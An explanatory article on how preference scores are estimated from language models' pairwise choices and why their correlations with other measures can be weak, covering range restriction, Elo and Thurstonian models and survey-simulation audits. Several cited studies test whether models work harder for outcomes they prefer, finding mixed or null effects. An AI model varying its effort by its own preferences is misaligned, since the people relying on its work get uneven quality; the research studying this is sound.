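# Range restriction and weak correlations in preference scores from language models

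## How pairwise choices become preference scores, and what a correlation measures

A preference score is a number that researchers estimate for an option from the choices a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, makes between that option and others. The options can be tasks, charities or possible states of the world. Interest in models' preferences has grown since 2025, partly because a model might steer its work towards what it prefers, and partly because preferences may matter for the welfare of AI systems. Researchers test whether the scores mean anything beyond the choices they come from by correlating them with other measures, such as how hard a task is, what the model reports about itself, and how well it later works.

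These correlations are sometimes weak, and range restriction is one possible reason. It occurs when researchers select options in a way that makes their scores vary less than those in the wider set they want to draw conclusions about. A relation that is clear across the wider set can then be hard to see. Noise and faults in the measuring scale can also obscure a relation, and sometimes there is no relation.

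Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, then used the choices to rank the recipients for each model. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients directly, in a single answer. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of .91 to .92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores also predicted which recipient a model would advise a user to donate to. The researchers then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for one of the recipients. Accuracy rose with preference for the recipient in two models, tended to fall in one, and had no detectable relation to preference in the other two. On longer tasks that required tools, none of the five models performed measurably better for the recipients it preferred.

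Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a sharper contrast. Their scores predicted on average 94% of the choices not used to fit them. But when they promised a model that good writing would bring about an outcome it preferred, blind judges favoured that writing over writing done for a dispreferred outcome only 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

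Either there is no relation or the study could not have shown one, and the answer may differ between the two studies. Slama and colleagues call their tool-use test underpowered, since it covered only the five most and five least preferred entities per model. Zhou and Ackerman have better evidence that their test could detect a change in quality, because an instruction to make an effort raised judged quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Going further requires knowing what the scores are and what a correlation measures.

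### From choices to scores

Several of these studies use the procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researcher describes two options, asks which one the model would prefer, and tells it to answer only "A" or "B". The researcher then swaps the two and asks again, because many models favour whichever option comes first (or second) regardless of content. The researcher repeats the question at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, and records the proportion of times the model chooses each option, say 7 out of 10. Finally, a computer fits one number to each option so that the numbers together reproduce the proportions as closely as possible.

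Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied this design to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The options were 144 short classroom scenarios, written in German and based on 48 educational principles that a panel of experts had evaluated. Each principle had one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. Autenrieth asked about all 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 possible pairs ten times each, five times in each order, which gave 102,960 answers. In about 74% of pairs, the model gave the same verdict all ten times. The fitted scores ranged from +6.62, for automatic adaptation to a learner's visual impairment, to −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior. They correctly predicted the direction of 92.79% of the pairs. Only 22 of 10,000 sampled triplets contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce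 a cycle in about a quarter of triplets.

So the choices were very orderly, but Autenrieth leaves it to later research to determine whether they predict how GPT-5.1 treats an actual pupil.

Asking about every pair soon takes too many queries. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones. When pairs are selected this way, options are compared with different alternatives, and an option's win rate depends partly on which alternatives it was compared with. Researchers therefore fit a model instead of just counting wins.

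Studies also differ in whether the model has to act on its choice. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, meaning what a model says it prefers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they picked. This comes closer to measuring revealed preferences, meaning those that show in what a model does.

#### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo points

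The simplest way to get from proportions to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the scores:

$$\ln \frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)} = s_i - s_j$$

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. Researchers therefore usually set the average score to zero. A score of zero then means that the option is average among those scored, not that the model is indifferent to it in any absolute sense.

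Many papers report Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. The conversion is

$$\text{Elo} = s \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \approx 173.7 \, s$$

One unit of log-odds is about 174 points. Wang and colleagues found that a gap of 600 points is typical between a model's most and least preferred types of question, which means the preferred type should win 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues fit all comparisons at once, whereas chess federations update ratings after each game. The winner gains $K(1 - P)$ points, where $P$ is the winner's probability of winning under the old ratings and $K$ is a fixed step size, and the loser drops by the same amount. Ratings computed this way depend somewhat on the step size and the order of the comparisons.

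Suppose a model compares options A, B and C, with 20 answers per pair. It picks A over B 15 times, B over C 15 times and A over C 18 times. The odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, and their natural logarithms are 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20. The first two add up to the third, so scores of 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.10 for C match all three proportions. In Elo points, these scores are 191, 0 and −191. Real data rarely fit this well. If the model had picked A over C only 12 times, no three scores could match all three proportions, and the fitted scores would only approximate them.

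The size of the gaps also depends on how the method handles the order of the options. Suppose the 15 choices of A over B consist of 9 out of 10 when A came first and 6 out of 10 when it came second. Pooling them gives 75% and a gap of 191 points. Wang and colleagues instead add a constant to the log-odds for the advantage of the first position. For this pair alone, their method would give a larger gap of 226 points, because a bias towards one position moves the pooled proportion closer to 50%. On occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1.

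#### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues, Autenrieth, and Zhou and Ackerman all use a different model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Here the utility of an option is not a fixed number. It varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the option with the higher draw wins. This gives

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

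where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The mean $\mu$ serves as the preference score.

Separate variances let the model represent some options as being chosen less consistently than others. If two means are 1 apart and the variances sum to 1, the option with the higher mean is chosen 84% of the time; if the variances sum to 4, it is chosen 69% of the time. When the variances are equal, the Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models barely differ. In the example above, a Thurstonian model with equal variances would use the two proportions of 75% to predict 18.2 choices of A over C, compared with the 18 observed.

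Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the unit of a Thurstonian score is a convention of the fitting procedure. Multiplying Autenrieth's +6.62 by 174 therefore does not convert it to an Elo rating.

### Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and the slope

With a score $x_i$ for each of $n$ options, and an outcome $y_i$ such as the model's accuracy when working on it, the first thing to establish is how much the scores differ. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean:

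$$s_x^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Its square root $s_x$ is the standard deviation, or spread. Pearson's correlation coefficient then compares how scores and outcomes vary together with how much each varies by itself:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{s_x \, s_y}$$

The numerator is positive when options with above-average scores tend to have above-average outcomes. Dividing by the two spreads removes the units and keeps $r$ between −1 and 1. $r$ equals −1 or 1 only when the points fall on a straight line.

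Spearman's $\rho$ is the same calculation on ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an option's two ranks. The regression slope, finally, is the number of units by which the best-fitting straight line rises for each unit of score:

$$b = r \, \frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

Here are the three options again, with invented accuracies:

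| Option | Score in log-odds | Score in Elo points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 191 | 90% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| C | −1.10 | −191 | 85% |

For these numbers, $r$ is .78, $\rho$ is .50, and the slope is 1.3 percentage points of accuracy per 100 Elo points. Three points are far too few to draw any conclusions from. If the accuracies were instead 85.0%, 84.4% and 84.5%, the differences between them and the slope would be a tenth as large, but $r$ and $\rho$ would be the same.

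A high correlation can accompany a small effect. In the reading test of Slama and colleagues, the rank correlation between one model's preferences and its accuracy was .64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A large average effect can also produce a low correlation if the outcome varies a lot for other reasons. This is a good reason to report the slope as well. Zhou and Ackerman found that the win rate hardly changed as the gap in utility between the two promised outcomes grew, with a slope of 0.0040 and a 95% confidence interval of −0.0123 to 0.0203. The interval shows how large an effect is still compatible with the data, which a bare "no correlation" does not.

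Rearranging the formula for the slope gives $r = b \, s_x / s_y$. The correlation therefore depends on the spread of the scores, so $r$ reflects both the model and the options it was asked about.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust Pearson or Spearman more. Slama and colleagues use Spearman for their main tests. Wang and colleagues report both but find Pearson more informative because it accounts for the size of differences. The choice can matter a good deal. When Wang and colleagues correlated general capability with an aversion to tedious work across nine models that answered without a reasoning phase, they got a Pearson $r$ of .58 and a Spearman $\rho$ of .28 from the same data.

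Pearson's $r$ depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, while Spearman's $\rho$ depends only on their order. As Mazeika and colleagues note, coherent preferences by themselves determine a utility function only up to transformations that preserve order. The gap sizes come from the choice proportions and an assumed formula. If that formula is wrong, the error affects $r$ and the exchange rates between outcomes that some researchers compute from the scores, but it doesn't affect $\rho$ as long as the order is right.

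### Options within one model, or models with one another

To compute a correlation, a study must also define what counts as a point. In the reading test of Slama and colleagues, each point is an entity, all 72 points belong to the same model, and the coefficient measures whether that model does better for the entities it prefers. A study using Autenrieth's design would have 144 points, even though it collects 102,960 answers. Collecting more answers per pair adds no points, but it makes the scores more reliable, meaning that a larger share of their variance comes from real differences.

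Each point can instead be a whole model. Wang and colleagues measure how far the predicted choices of each of their 20 models lie from 50% on average. They find that this average strength of preference rises with capability, with an $r$ of .51 for questions from the website Quora.

A correlation across models is little evidence of a correlation across options within one model. More capable models have stronger preferences, and they presumably also make fewer mistakes. Strength of preference and accuracy would then correlate across models even if no model ever worked harder on a task because it liked that task. Slama and colleagues similarly note that earlier evidence that values carry over from one context to another came from comparing models, not from comparing entities within a single model. Testing whether a model acts on its preferences requires comparing options within that model, and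 a narrow range of scores is mostly a problem for those comparisons.

Some studies use one set of correlations as data for another. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) first computed, for each model, the rank correlation between its stated ordering of 16 values and the ordering revealed by its choices in moral dilemmas. They then correlated those coefficients with capability across 16 models. This second correlation was −.20 when the models had to pick a side in every question, and .58 when the stated comparisons also let them answer that two values were equal or that it depends. The same change raised LLaMA-3.1-405B's first-stage coefficient from about .2 to about .7. The models used the new answers in at least 48% of the stated comparisons, so the forced choices had ranked many values between which a model had no clear preference. Those arbitrary rankings can lower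 a model's coefficient before anyone compares it with another model's.

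## Why a narrow numerical interval is not in itself a problem

A correlation coefficient does not depend on the unit of the scores, so the width of the interval they fall in does not by itself affect it. If all of a model's preference scores lie between 0.48 and 0.52, they can still correlate with other variables.

### Rescaling leaves the correlation unchanged

Multiply every score by a positive constant $c$ and add a constant $a$:

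$$x_i' = a + c\,x_i$$

The mean becomes $a + c\bar{x}$, so every score now lies $c$ times as far from the mean as before. That makes the numerator of Pearson's $r$ $c$ times as large. It also makes the spread of the scores $c$ times as large, and the spread is in the denominator:

$$r' = \frac{c \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{c\,s_x\,s_y} = r$$

The two $c$'s cancel, and $a$ dropped out when we subtracted the mean. Spearman's $\rho$ also stays the same, because the order of the options doesn't change. But the slope becomes $b/c$, so halving all the scores doubles the slope.

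Here are five options with invented accuracies. The third column contains the same scores multiplied by 2,000, minus 950.

| Option | Score | Rescaled score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 10 | 70% |
| B | 0.49 | 30 | 75% |
| C | 0.50 | 50 | 80% |
| D | 0.51 | 70 | 85% |
| E | 0.52 | 90 | 90% |

The correlation with accuracy is exactly 1 in both cases. If C and D swapped accuracies, it would be .90 in both cases.

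Unlike a linear rescaling, rounding can change $r$. Rounded to one decimal place, all five scores in the second column become 0.5, so they have no spread and $r$ is undefined. The same rounding leaves the scores in the third column unchanged. Scores in a narrow interval need enough decimal places, which are easy to provide.

### Narrow compared with what?

Scores are "narrow" only in comparison with something else, and three comparisons matter for correlations. Scores can be narrow relative to a reference pool, in which case range restriction lowers the correlation by an amount that depends on the ratio of the two spreads. They can be narrow relative to noise, in which case reliability is low and much of the ranking is due to chance. They can also be narrow relative to the underlying preferences because the scale flattens differences, as when choices are already so one-sided that a stronger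 preference would not change them.

A fourth possibility is that the model is close to indifferent. If the scores in the table are win rates, the model chooses even its favourite option only 52% of the time, which is a lead of 14 Elo points over an average option. Near-indifference is a finding about the model, not a defect of the study. A researcher who stretched the scores to resemble another model's would be inventing strong preferences. Near-indifference also doesn't rule out a correlation, as the table shows.

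A narrow interval does make the correlation harder to detect. With 100 independent answers per option, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 percentage points, which is wider than the whole interval from 0.48 to 0.52. With 10,000 answers per option, it is half a percentage point, and the order of the five options begins to show.

Near-indifference is also easy to confuse with a flattening scale. Suppose a model has a position bias of 964 Elo points, as Llama 3.3 70B does on occupational tasks, and also prefers one task to another at odds of 3 to 1. If a researcher asks about the pair in both orders and pools the answers, the preferred task wins only 50.5% of the time, so the model looks indifferent despite its clear preference.

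### What standardising hides

Researchers often standardise scores before they analyse or plot them, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s_x}$$

Standardising the scores is another linear rescaling, so it does not change $r$, and it makes regression coefficients easier to compare across measures with different units. But the standardised scores have a standard deviation of 1 whatever their original spread.

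Suppose one model's scores for five tasks are −14, −7, 0, 7 and 14 Elo points, and another's are −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400. After standardising, both sets become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. But the first model should choose its favourite task over its least favourite 54% of the time, and the second should do so 99% of the time. A reader who sees only the standardised scores cannot tell the nearly indifferent model from the one with strong preferences.

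Standardising hides the other three conditions in the same way. If a study standardises the options it used and the reference pool separately, both have a spread of 1, and readers can't compute the spread ratio from them. Scores that are pure noise also get a spread of 1. A win rate of 98% is clearly close to the top of its scale, but a reader can't tell whether a standardised score of 1.2 is. Standardising doesn't undo the flattening, because it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

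A study can easily remedy this by reporting the original spread and standard errors next to the standardised results, or by dividing by the spread of the reference pool instead, so that options with a quarter of the pool's spread have a spread of 0.25. The original spread of Thurstonian scores is not informative by itself because their unit is a convention, so it is better to report the choice probabilities that the fitted model implies for typical pairs.

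### Survey answers with less spread and higher correlations

Even if the unit is irrelevant, one might still worry that a smaller spread on the same scale always lowers correlations. Research that uses language models as stand-ins for survey respondents is a hard test of that belief. Its correlations are computed across simulated people instead of options, but the statistics are the same.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees filled in during March and April 2020. It has 68 statements in 12 subscales, covering work performance, attitudes to change and engagement, and each statement is rated from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees. Each profile contained eleven facts, such as age, education, position and sector, but not the employee's answers. For each profile,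 they instructed the model to rate all 68 statements in one go as that employee would, and to use the full range of the scale.

For the median model, the spread of answers to a statement was 0.55 times the human spread on work performance and 0.47 times on work engagement. Yet internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's α, was higher than in the human data in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale. Cronbach's α is high when the statements in a subscale rank respondents in much the same way.

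In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the same researchers extended the audit to 47 models that write out their answers:

| Measure | Humans | Median of 47 models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers to a statement, relative to humans | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Mean correlation between statements | .22 | .36 |
| Median α of the subscales | .81 | .88 |
| Share of variance along the main common direction | 28% | 49% |

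The spread almost halved while the correlations rose, so a small spread does not always lower correlations. This is not evidence that the small spread raised them.

#### Less variable does not mean more consistent

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė do draw that conclusion. They argue that the restricted range inflates α because less variable answers are more consistent for that reason alone, and that it inflates correlations because there is less variance to disagree on. The formula for α doesn't support this. For $k$ statements with answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$, it is

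$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}(Y_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_{j} Y_j\right)}\right)$$

If every answer moved halfway towards the average answer to its statement, all the variances in the fraction would fall to a quarter of their original values. Neither α nor the correlations between statements would change, so the answers would be just as consistent.

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, makes the explanation look worse. It divides the variance of an answer into a part $T$ that all the statements share and a remainder $E$, the noise. If all statements are alike in this respect, the correlation between any two of them is

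$$r = \frac{T}{T + E}$$

If the respondents become more similar and the noise $E$ stays constant, $T$ falls and the correlation goes down. The audit found the opposite, so the noise must have shrunk as well.

If the human variance is set to 100, a correlation of .22 means that 22 units are shared and 78 are noise. The models' spread is 0.54 times the human spread, which gives a total variance of 29, and a correlation of .36 divides this into about 10 shared units and 19 of noise. The shared part fell to about half its human size, and the noise to about a quarter. These figures are only approximate, because they combine medians from different models and treat all the statements as equivalent. Even without the models' correlation, we could tell that the noise had shrunk, because 78 units of noise would keep the spread at 88% of the human value or higher even if all the simulated people were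 identical.

Calling the remainder "noise" is slightly misleading, because in people it includes both careless answers and real opinions about one statement that do not follow from opinions about the others. For example, someone can work hard and dislike planning. A simulated respondent without such opinions has a higher α but imitates a person less well.

The differences between models also count against the idea that a narrow range creates consistency. The follow-up includes 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of the rating scale instead of writing text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė convert each set of probabilities to an average rating and round it to a whole point. Their published figures give a correlation of .83 between a decision model's relative spread and its median α, so the models with the narrowest answers tended to be the least consistent. Rounding probably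 contributes to this, since it adds errors of up to half a point however small the real differences are. Among the models that write text, GPT-5.4-mini had a spread of 0.28, about half the median, but its α was .72, below the human .81.

In a similar case, a simulated retirement survey, a smaller spread did go with weaker relations. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, had a model simulate Americans rating statements about their finances from 1 to 7. Given only a person's age, gender and country, the model produced future orientation scores with a spread of 0.16 points, compared with 0.52 when given seven facts. The sparser profiles also made the scales less reliable, and attitudes and knowledge then explained 50% of the variance in reported saving instead of 81%.

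#### Why the noise shrank

A narrow numerical interval is not in itself a problem, partly because models tend to answer consistently when asked again. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė presented the same 30 profiles to each model 20 times. Of the 31 models with usable repeats, 23 were at least as stable as people who retake such questionnaires, based on published figures for people. The median model had a stability coefficient of .87, compared with .78 for people.

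Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, offer a more direct test. They compared 6,245 Korean adults who had rated their own computer and smartphone skills with 1,300 simulated adults of matching age, education, region and sex. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rated each of the 14 skills in a separate request, so it could not adjust a rating to fit earlier ones. The simulated adults' estimated skills had 0.62 times the human spread for computers and 0.73 times for smartphones. Song and Hong then simulated respondents with the model's average and spread but human noise. α fell by about .055 in that simulation, but by only .021 for computers and .001 for smartphones in the model's actual answers. The simulation also used the model's much higher average skill, which may account for part of the .055 drop. When the model answered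 three times for the same person, its answers varied only about a third as much as the human data would imply, which also suggests that they contained less noise than human answers.

Stability alone cannot explain why the answers vary together, because a perfectly stable respondent could still hold 68 unrelated opinions. A general habit of agreeing is also an unlikely explanation. The average shift towards agreement in the original audit was only 0.24 human standard deviations, and a shift common to all respondents adds a constant, which leaves correlations unchanged. The models also tended to reject negatively worded statements when they accepted positively worded ones, as a respondent who attends to the content should.

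Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest instead that a model forms a single impression from the profile, such as "hardworking", and applies it everywhere. Their results fit this hypothesis. On average, 67% of the subscale pairs they could test were too closely related to count as distinct, compared with 33% in the human data.

The decision models' probabilities give an average answer before any rounding or random draw. Differences between respondents in these averages were small, at 2% to 30% of the total variance in the answers. But a single common direction accounted for 52% to 85% of the variance in the averages, and only 24% to 49% after they were rounded to whole points. The averages were therefore strongly correlated despite their narrow range, and rounding weakened those correlations.

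Even so, the models were not good at predicting real people. In the follow-up, the rank correlation between a model's single answer and that of the person it was imitating averaged only .10 to .20 per statement. Answers from one source can correlate highly because one impression shapes all of them. The same can happen when a study correlates a model's preference scores with the model's own ratings of the same tasks. If one favourable impression of a task drives both, they can agree closely without either predicting how well the model works on it.

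## Selecting similar options lowers the correlation

Suppose a model writes better when it likes the task, but a researcher looks for this effect only among tasks the model likes about equally. Preference then explains little of the variation in quality because preference hardly varies, while luck, topic difficulty and other influences on quality vary as much as before. The correlation will be lower than across a broader set of tasks, even though the model behaves the same way.

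Karl Pearson derived the mathematics in 1903 while studying how natural selection for one organ changes the correlations between others. Robert Thorndike applied it to personnel selection in 1949. Employers have the same problem as our researcher, because they only see the performance of the people they hired. Thorndike's best-known example comes from American pilot training in the Second World War, when 1,036 candidates started training regardless of their aptitude scores. The scores correlated .64 with success in training across all the candidates, but .18 among the 136 whose scores met the stricter standard of later years.

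### How far the correlation falls

The derivation compares the options in a study with a reference pool, the wider set of options about which the study is meant to draw conclusions. In the pool, the outcome $y$ depends on the preference score $x$ along a straight line, with some scatter $e$ around it:

$$y = a + b\,x + e$$

The derivation assumes that the relation is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is equally large everywhere, and that the researcher selects options by their scores alone. It doesn't require the scores to follow a normal distribution.

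Since the scatter is unrelated to the score, the variance of the outcome is the sum of two parts:

$$s_y^2 = b^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2$$

Selection multiplies the spread of the scores by $u$, the spread ratio, and changes neither $b$ nor $s_e$. The correlation among the selected options is therefore

$$r' = \frac{b\,u\,s_x}{\sqrt{b^2 u^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2}}$$

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $s_y$ gets rid of the units. Because $b\,s_x / s_y$ equals $r$ and $s_e^2 / s_y^2$ equals $1 - r^2$, the result is

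$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Say the scores in the pool have a spread of 200 Elo points, judges' ratings of the model's work have a spread of 10 points, and the two correlate at .60. Preference then accounts for a spread of 6 points in the ratings, and scatter accounts for 8, since $6^2 + 8^2 = 10^2$. If the researcher studies tasks whose scores have a spread of only 80 Elo points, $u$ is 0.40 and preference contributes 2.4 points, but the scatter is still 8. The ratings then have a spread of 8.35 points, and the correlation falls to 2.4 / 8.35, or .29.

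| Correlation in the pool | u = 0.8 | u = 0.6 | u = 0.4 | u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .24 | .19 | .12 | .06 |
| .60 | .51 | .41 | .29 | .15 |
| .90 | .86 | .78 | .64 | .38 |

Weak correlations shrink almost in proportion to $u$, while strong ones shrink proportionally less. Selection of this kind cannot reverse the sign of a correlation or reduce it to exactly zero unless the scores have no spread left, but it can easily make a correlation too small to detect. A study needs about 20 options to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .60 at the usual 5% significance level, and more than 90 to have the same chance of detecting one of .29.

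Ordinary choices about which tasks to keep can produce a spread ratio as low as 0.40. If the scores in the pool are normally distributed, keeping only the top half gives a ratio of 0.60, and keeping only the top tenth gives 0.41. Keeping the middle half gives 0.38, so a researcher who drops the highest and lowest quarters, perhaps for tidiness, loses slightly more spread than one who keeps only the top tenth.

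A small set of options doesn't necessarily have a restricted range of scores. Wang and colleagues randomly selected at most 20 tasks per sector from a large set of occupational tasks. Random selection makes the estimates less precise, but it doesn't systematically bring the scores within a sector closer together.

### The slope stays the same

Selection on the score doesn't alter the regression slope. In the example, ratings rise by 3 points per 100 Elo points in the whole pool. Among the selected tasks, the slope is

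$$b' = r' \, \frac{s_y'}{s_x'} = 0.287 \times \frac{8.35}{80} = 0.030$$

which is again 3 points per 100 Elo points. A study that reports the slope would thus reach the same estimate of the effect with either set of tasks, while one that reports only the correlation would seem to find a much weaker relation in the narrow set.

The slope estimate is less certain in the narrow set because its standard error is inversely proportional to the spread of the scores. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 0.4 points per 100 Elo points in the full pool and 1.0 in the narrow set.

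The slope is unaffected only if the researcher selects on the score. Suppose the researcher instead drops the tasks on which the model did very well or very badly, until the spread of the *ratings* is 0.40 of what it was. If scores and ratings are jointly normal, the correlation again falls to .29, because correlation is symmetric in the two variables. But the slope also falls, from 3 points per 100 Elo points to 0.7. In capability testing, researchers often discard tasks that turn out too easy or too hard for a model, but doing so here would greatly reduce both the correlation and the slope.

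#### When the relation is not a straight line

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, now reports slopes when it measures which tasks its models prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the company's tests of the model, describes how this works. Anthropic generated families of tasks that differed in one attribute, such as difficulty or harm, and kept the rest of the request fixed. The model chose between each version and a fixed set of reference tasks. The slope is the average change in the win rate per unit of the attribute. (So here the attribute is $x$ and preference is $y$, but the statistics are the same.)

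In the full curves, preference rises with difficulty up to a point and then falls for every model tested, so a slope alone doesn't describe the relationship. Mythos 5 has the most positive slope for difficulty, yet its preference scores are lower for the hardest tasks than for somewhat easier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a larger drop for the hardest tasks. A study that used only easy and medium tasks would find a stronger preference for difficulty in these models than one that also included the hardest.

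With a curve like this, a narrower range can even raise the correlation. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10 in whole numbers and preference falls with the square of the distance from 5, the correlation is zero over the full range, .96 from 0 to 5, and −.96 from 5 to 10. All three figures are correct, but the formula for $r'$ cannot convert one into another.

Wang and colleagues avoid the straight-line assumption by giving each level of a feature its own coefficient. If helpfulness can be low, medium or high, they estimate separately how medium and high compare with a reference level, holding the other features constant. A preference for the medium level would show up in the results instead of cancelling out.

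The formula is also inaccurate when scatter is uneven. If a model gets nearly everything right on the tasks it likes most, accuracy varies little among them. A study of those tasks alone would have less scatter than the pool, so the correlation would fall by less than the formula predicts.

### Selection on a third variable

Researchers rarely know the preference scores before they choose their options, so they usually select on another variable. They may leave out harmful requests or keep only tasks of medium difficulty. Selection then affects the scores and the outcome through their relationships with that variable.

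Call the third variable $z$, let $u_z$ be its spread ratio, and write $k$ for $1 - u_z^2$. If both measures depend on $z$ along straight lines with even scatter, the correlation after selection is

$$r_{xy}' = \frac{r_{xy} - k\,r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - k\,r_{xz}^2)(1 - k\,r_{yz}^2)}}$$

When every selected option has the same value of $z$, $k$ is 1 and the formula gives the partial correlation, which is the correlation between $x$ and $y$ with $z$ held constant.

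Suppose a model's reported preferences correlate .60 with its choices, and harmfulness correlates −.70 with both. Reducing the spread of harmfulness to 0.40 of its original value lowers the correlation between reported preferences and choices to .32. The spread of reported preferences falls much less, to 0.77 of its original value. A researcher who mistook this for direct selection on reported preferences and put 0.77 into the earlier formula would expect a correlation of .50, and might attribute the gap between .50 and .32 to a peculiarity of the model.

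The slope is no longer constant either. If reports and choices have equal spreads, it falls from .60 to .32 along with the correlation. Part of the original slope arose because the model both reported disliking harmful tasks and avoided them, and that part shrinks when the tasks vary much less in harm.

Selection on a third variable can also raise a correlation. Suppose a model prefers difficult tasks but does worse on them, so that difficulty correlates .50 with preference and −.50 with quality. Preference and quality correlate only .30 overall, because the model tends to make mistakes on the difficult tasks it likes. Reducing the spread of difficulty to 0.40 of its original value raises the correlation to .65. Researchers who want to know whether liking a task makes a model work better on it would do well to compare tasks of similar difficulty, even if this narrows the range of preference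 scores.

### Mixed groups and extreme options

Adding a group of very different options has the opposite effect from selecting similar ones, and can create a high correlation even if there is none within any group.

Imagine a pool in which 10% of the tasks are harmful. The model rates them far below the others and also avoids them in practice, so that they lie 4 within-group standard deviations lower on both measures. Among the harmful tasks, ratings and choices are unrelated, and the same is true among the rest. If $p$ is the share of harmful tasks, $d$ the gap and $\rho$ the correlation inside each group, the overall correlation is

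$$r = \frac{\rho + p(1-p)d^2}{1 + p(1-p)d^2}$$

If $p = 0.1$, $d = 4$ and $\rho = 0$, the term $p(1-p)d^2$ is 1.44 and the overall correlation is 1.44 / 2.44, or .59.

The model's ratings predict its choices only in that they indicate fairly well whether a task is harmful, and hence whether the model will avoid it. They are useless for predicting which of two ordinary tasks it will choose, even though this figure would look like good evidence that they predict its choices in general. Spearman's $\rho$ is less affected by the harmful tasks, since ranks limit how far they can be from the others, but it would still be about .27 with normally distributed scores.

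If the researcher removes the harmful tasks, the remaining scores have 0.64 times the original spread. If all the tasks had followed the same linear trend, the formula for direct selection would predict a drop in the correlation from .59 to .42. In this example, the correlation actually drops to zero. The size of the drop after removing a group is therefore informative, as long as the study also reports the change in spread.

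Picking only the most and least preferred options also inflates the correlation, because it makes the spread ratio $u$ greater than 1. If a study keeps only the top and bottom tenth of normally distributed scores, $u$ is 1.80, and the formula turns a correlation of .30 into .49 and one of .60 into .80. Unlike mixing groups, this selection cannot create a correlation where the pool has none, and it does not change the slope. It is a sensible way to look for an effect when every task is expensive to run, but the .49 overstates the correlation across all options, which is .30.

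The tool-use test of Slama and colleagues covered only the two ends of each model's ranking. This would roughly double the spread of the scores if they were normally distributed, so a narrow range of preferences is unlikely to explain a weak result in that test.

### Task preferences in Claude Mythos Preview

One of the largest published evaluations of a model's preferences mixes ordinary and harmful tasks. It appears in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and covers 3,600 tasks that a language model wrote and Anthropic filtered for realism. Of these, 3,170 were based on real usage, such as coding, writing, analysis and questions. The other 430 (12%) were on outlier topics. They included harmful requests, such as ones about hacking or dangerous substances, and "high-agency" tasks that let the model explore topics of its own choosing. Anthropic doesn't say how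 many of the 430 were harmful.

The model saw two tasks at a time and had to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic computed Elo ratings over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, a format that pairs competitors with similar results so far. If every task took part in every round, that makes 90,000 comparisons, or 1.4% of all possible pairs. Pairing tasks with similar results is not range restriction, because all 3,600 tasks still receive a rating, from the most popular to the least.

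A language model also scored every task on seven attributes, and Anthropic correlated these scores with the ratings. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the strongest predictors. Among the models tested, Mythos Preview had the highest correlation between ratings and difficulty, and was the only one with a statistically significant positive correlation between preference and agency.

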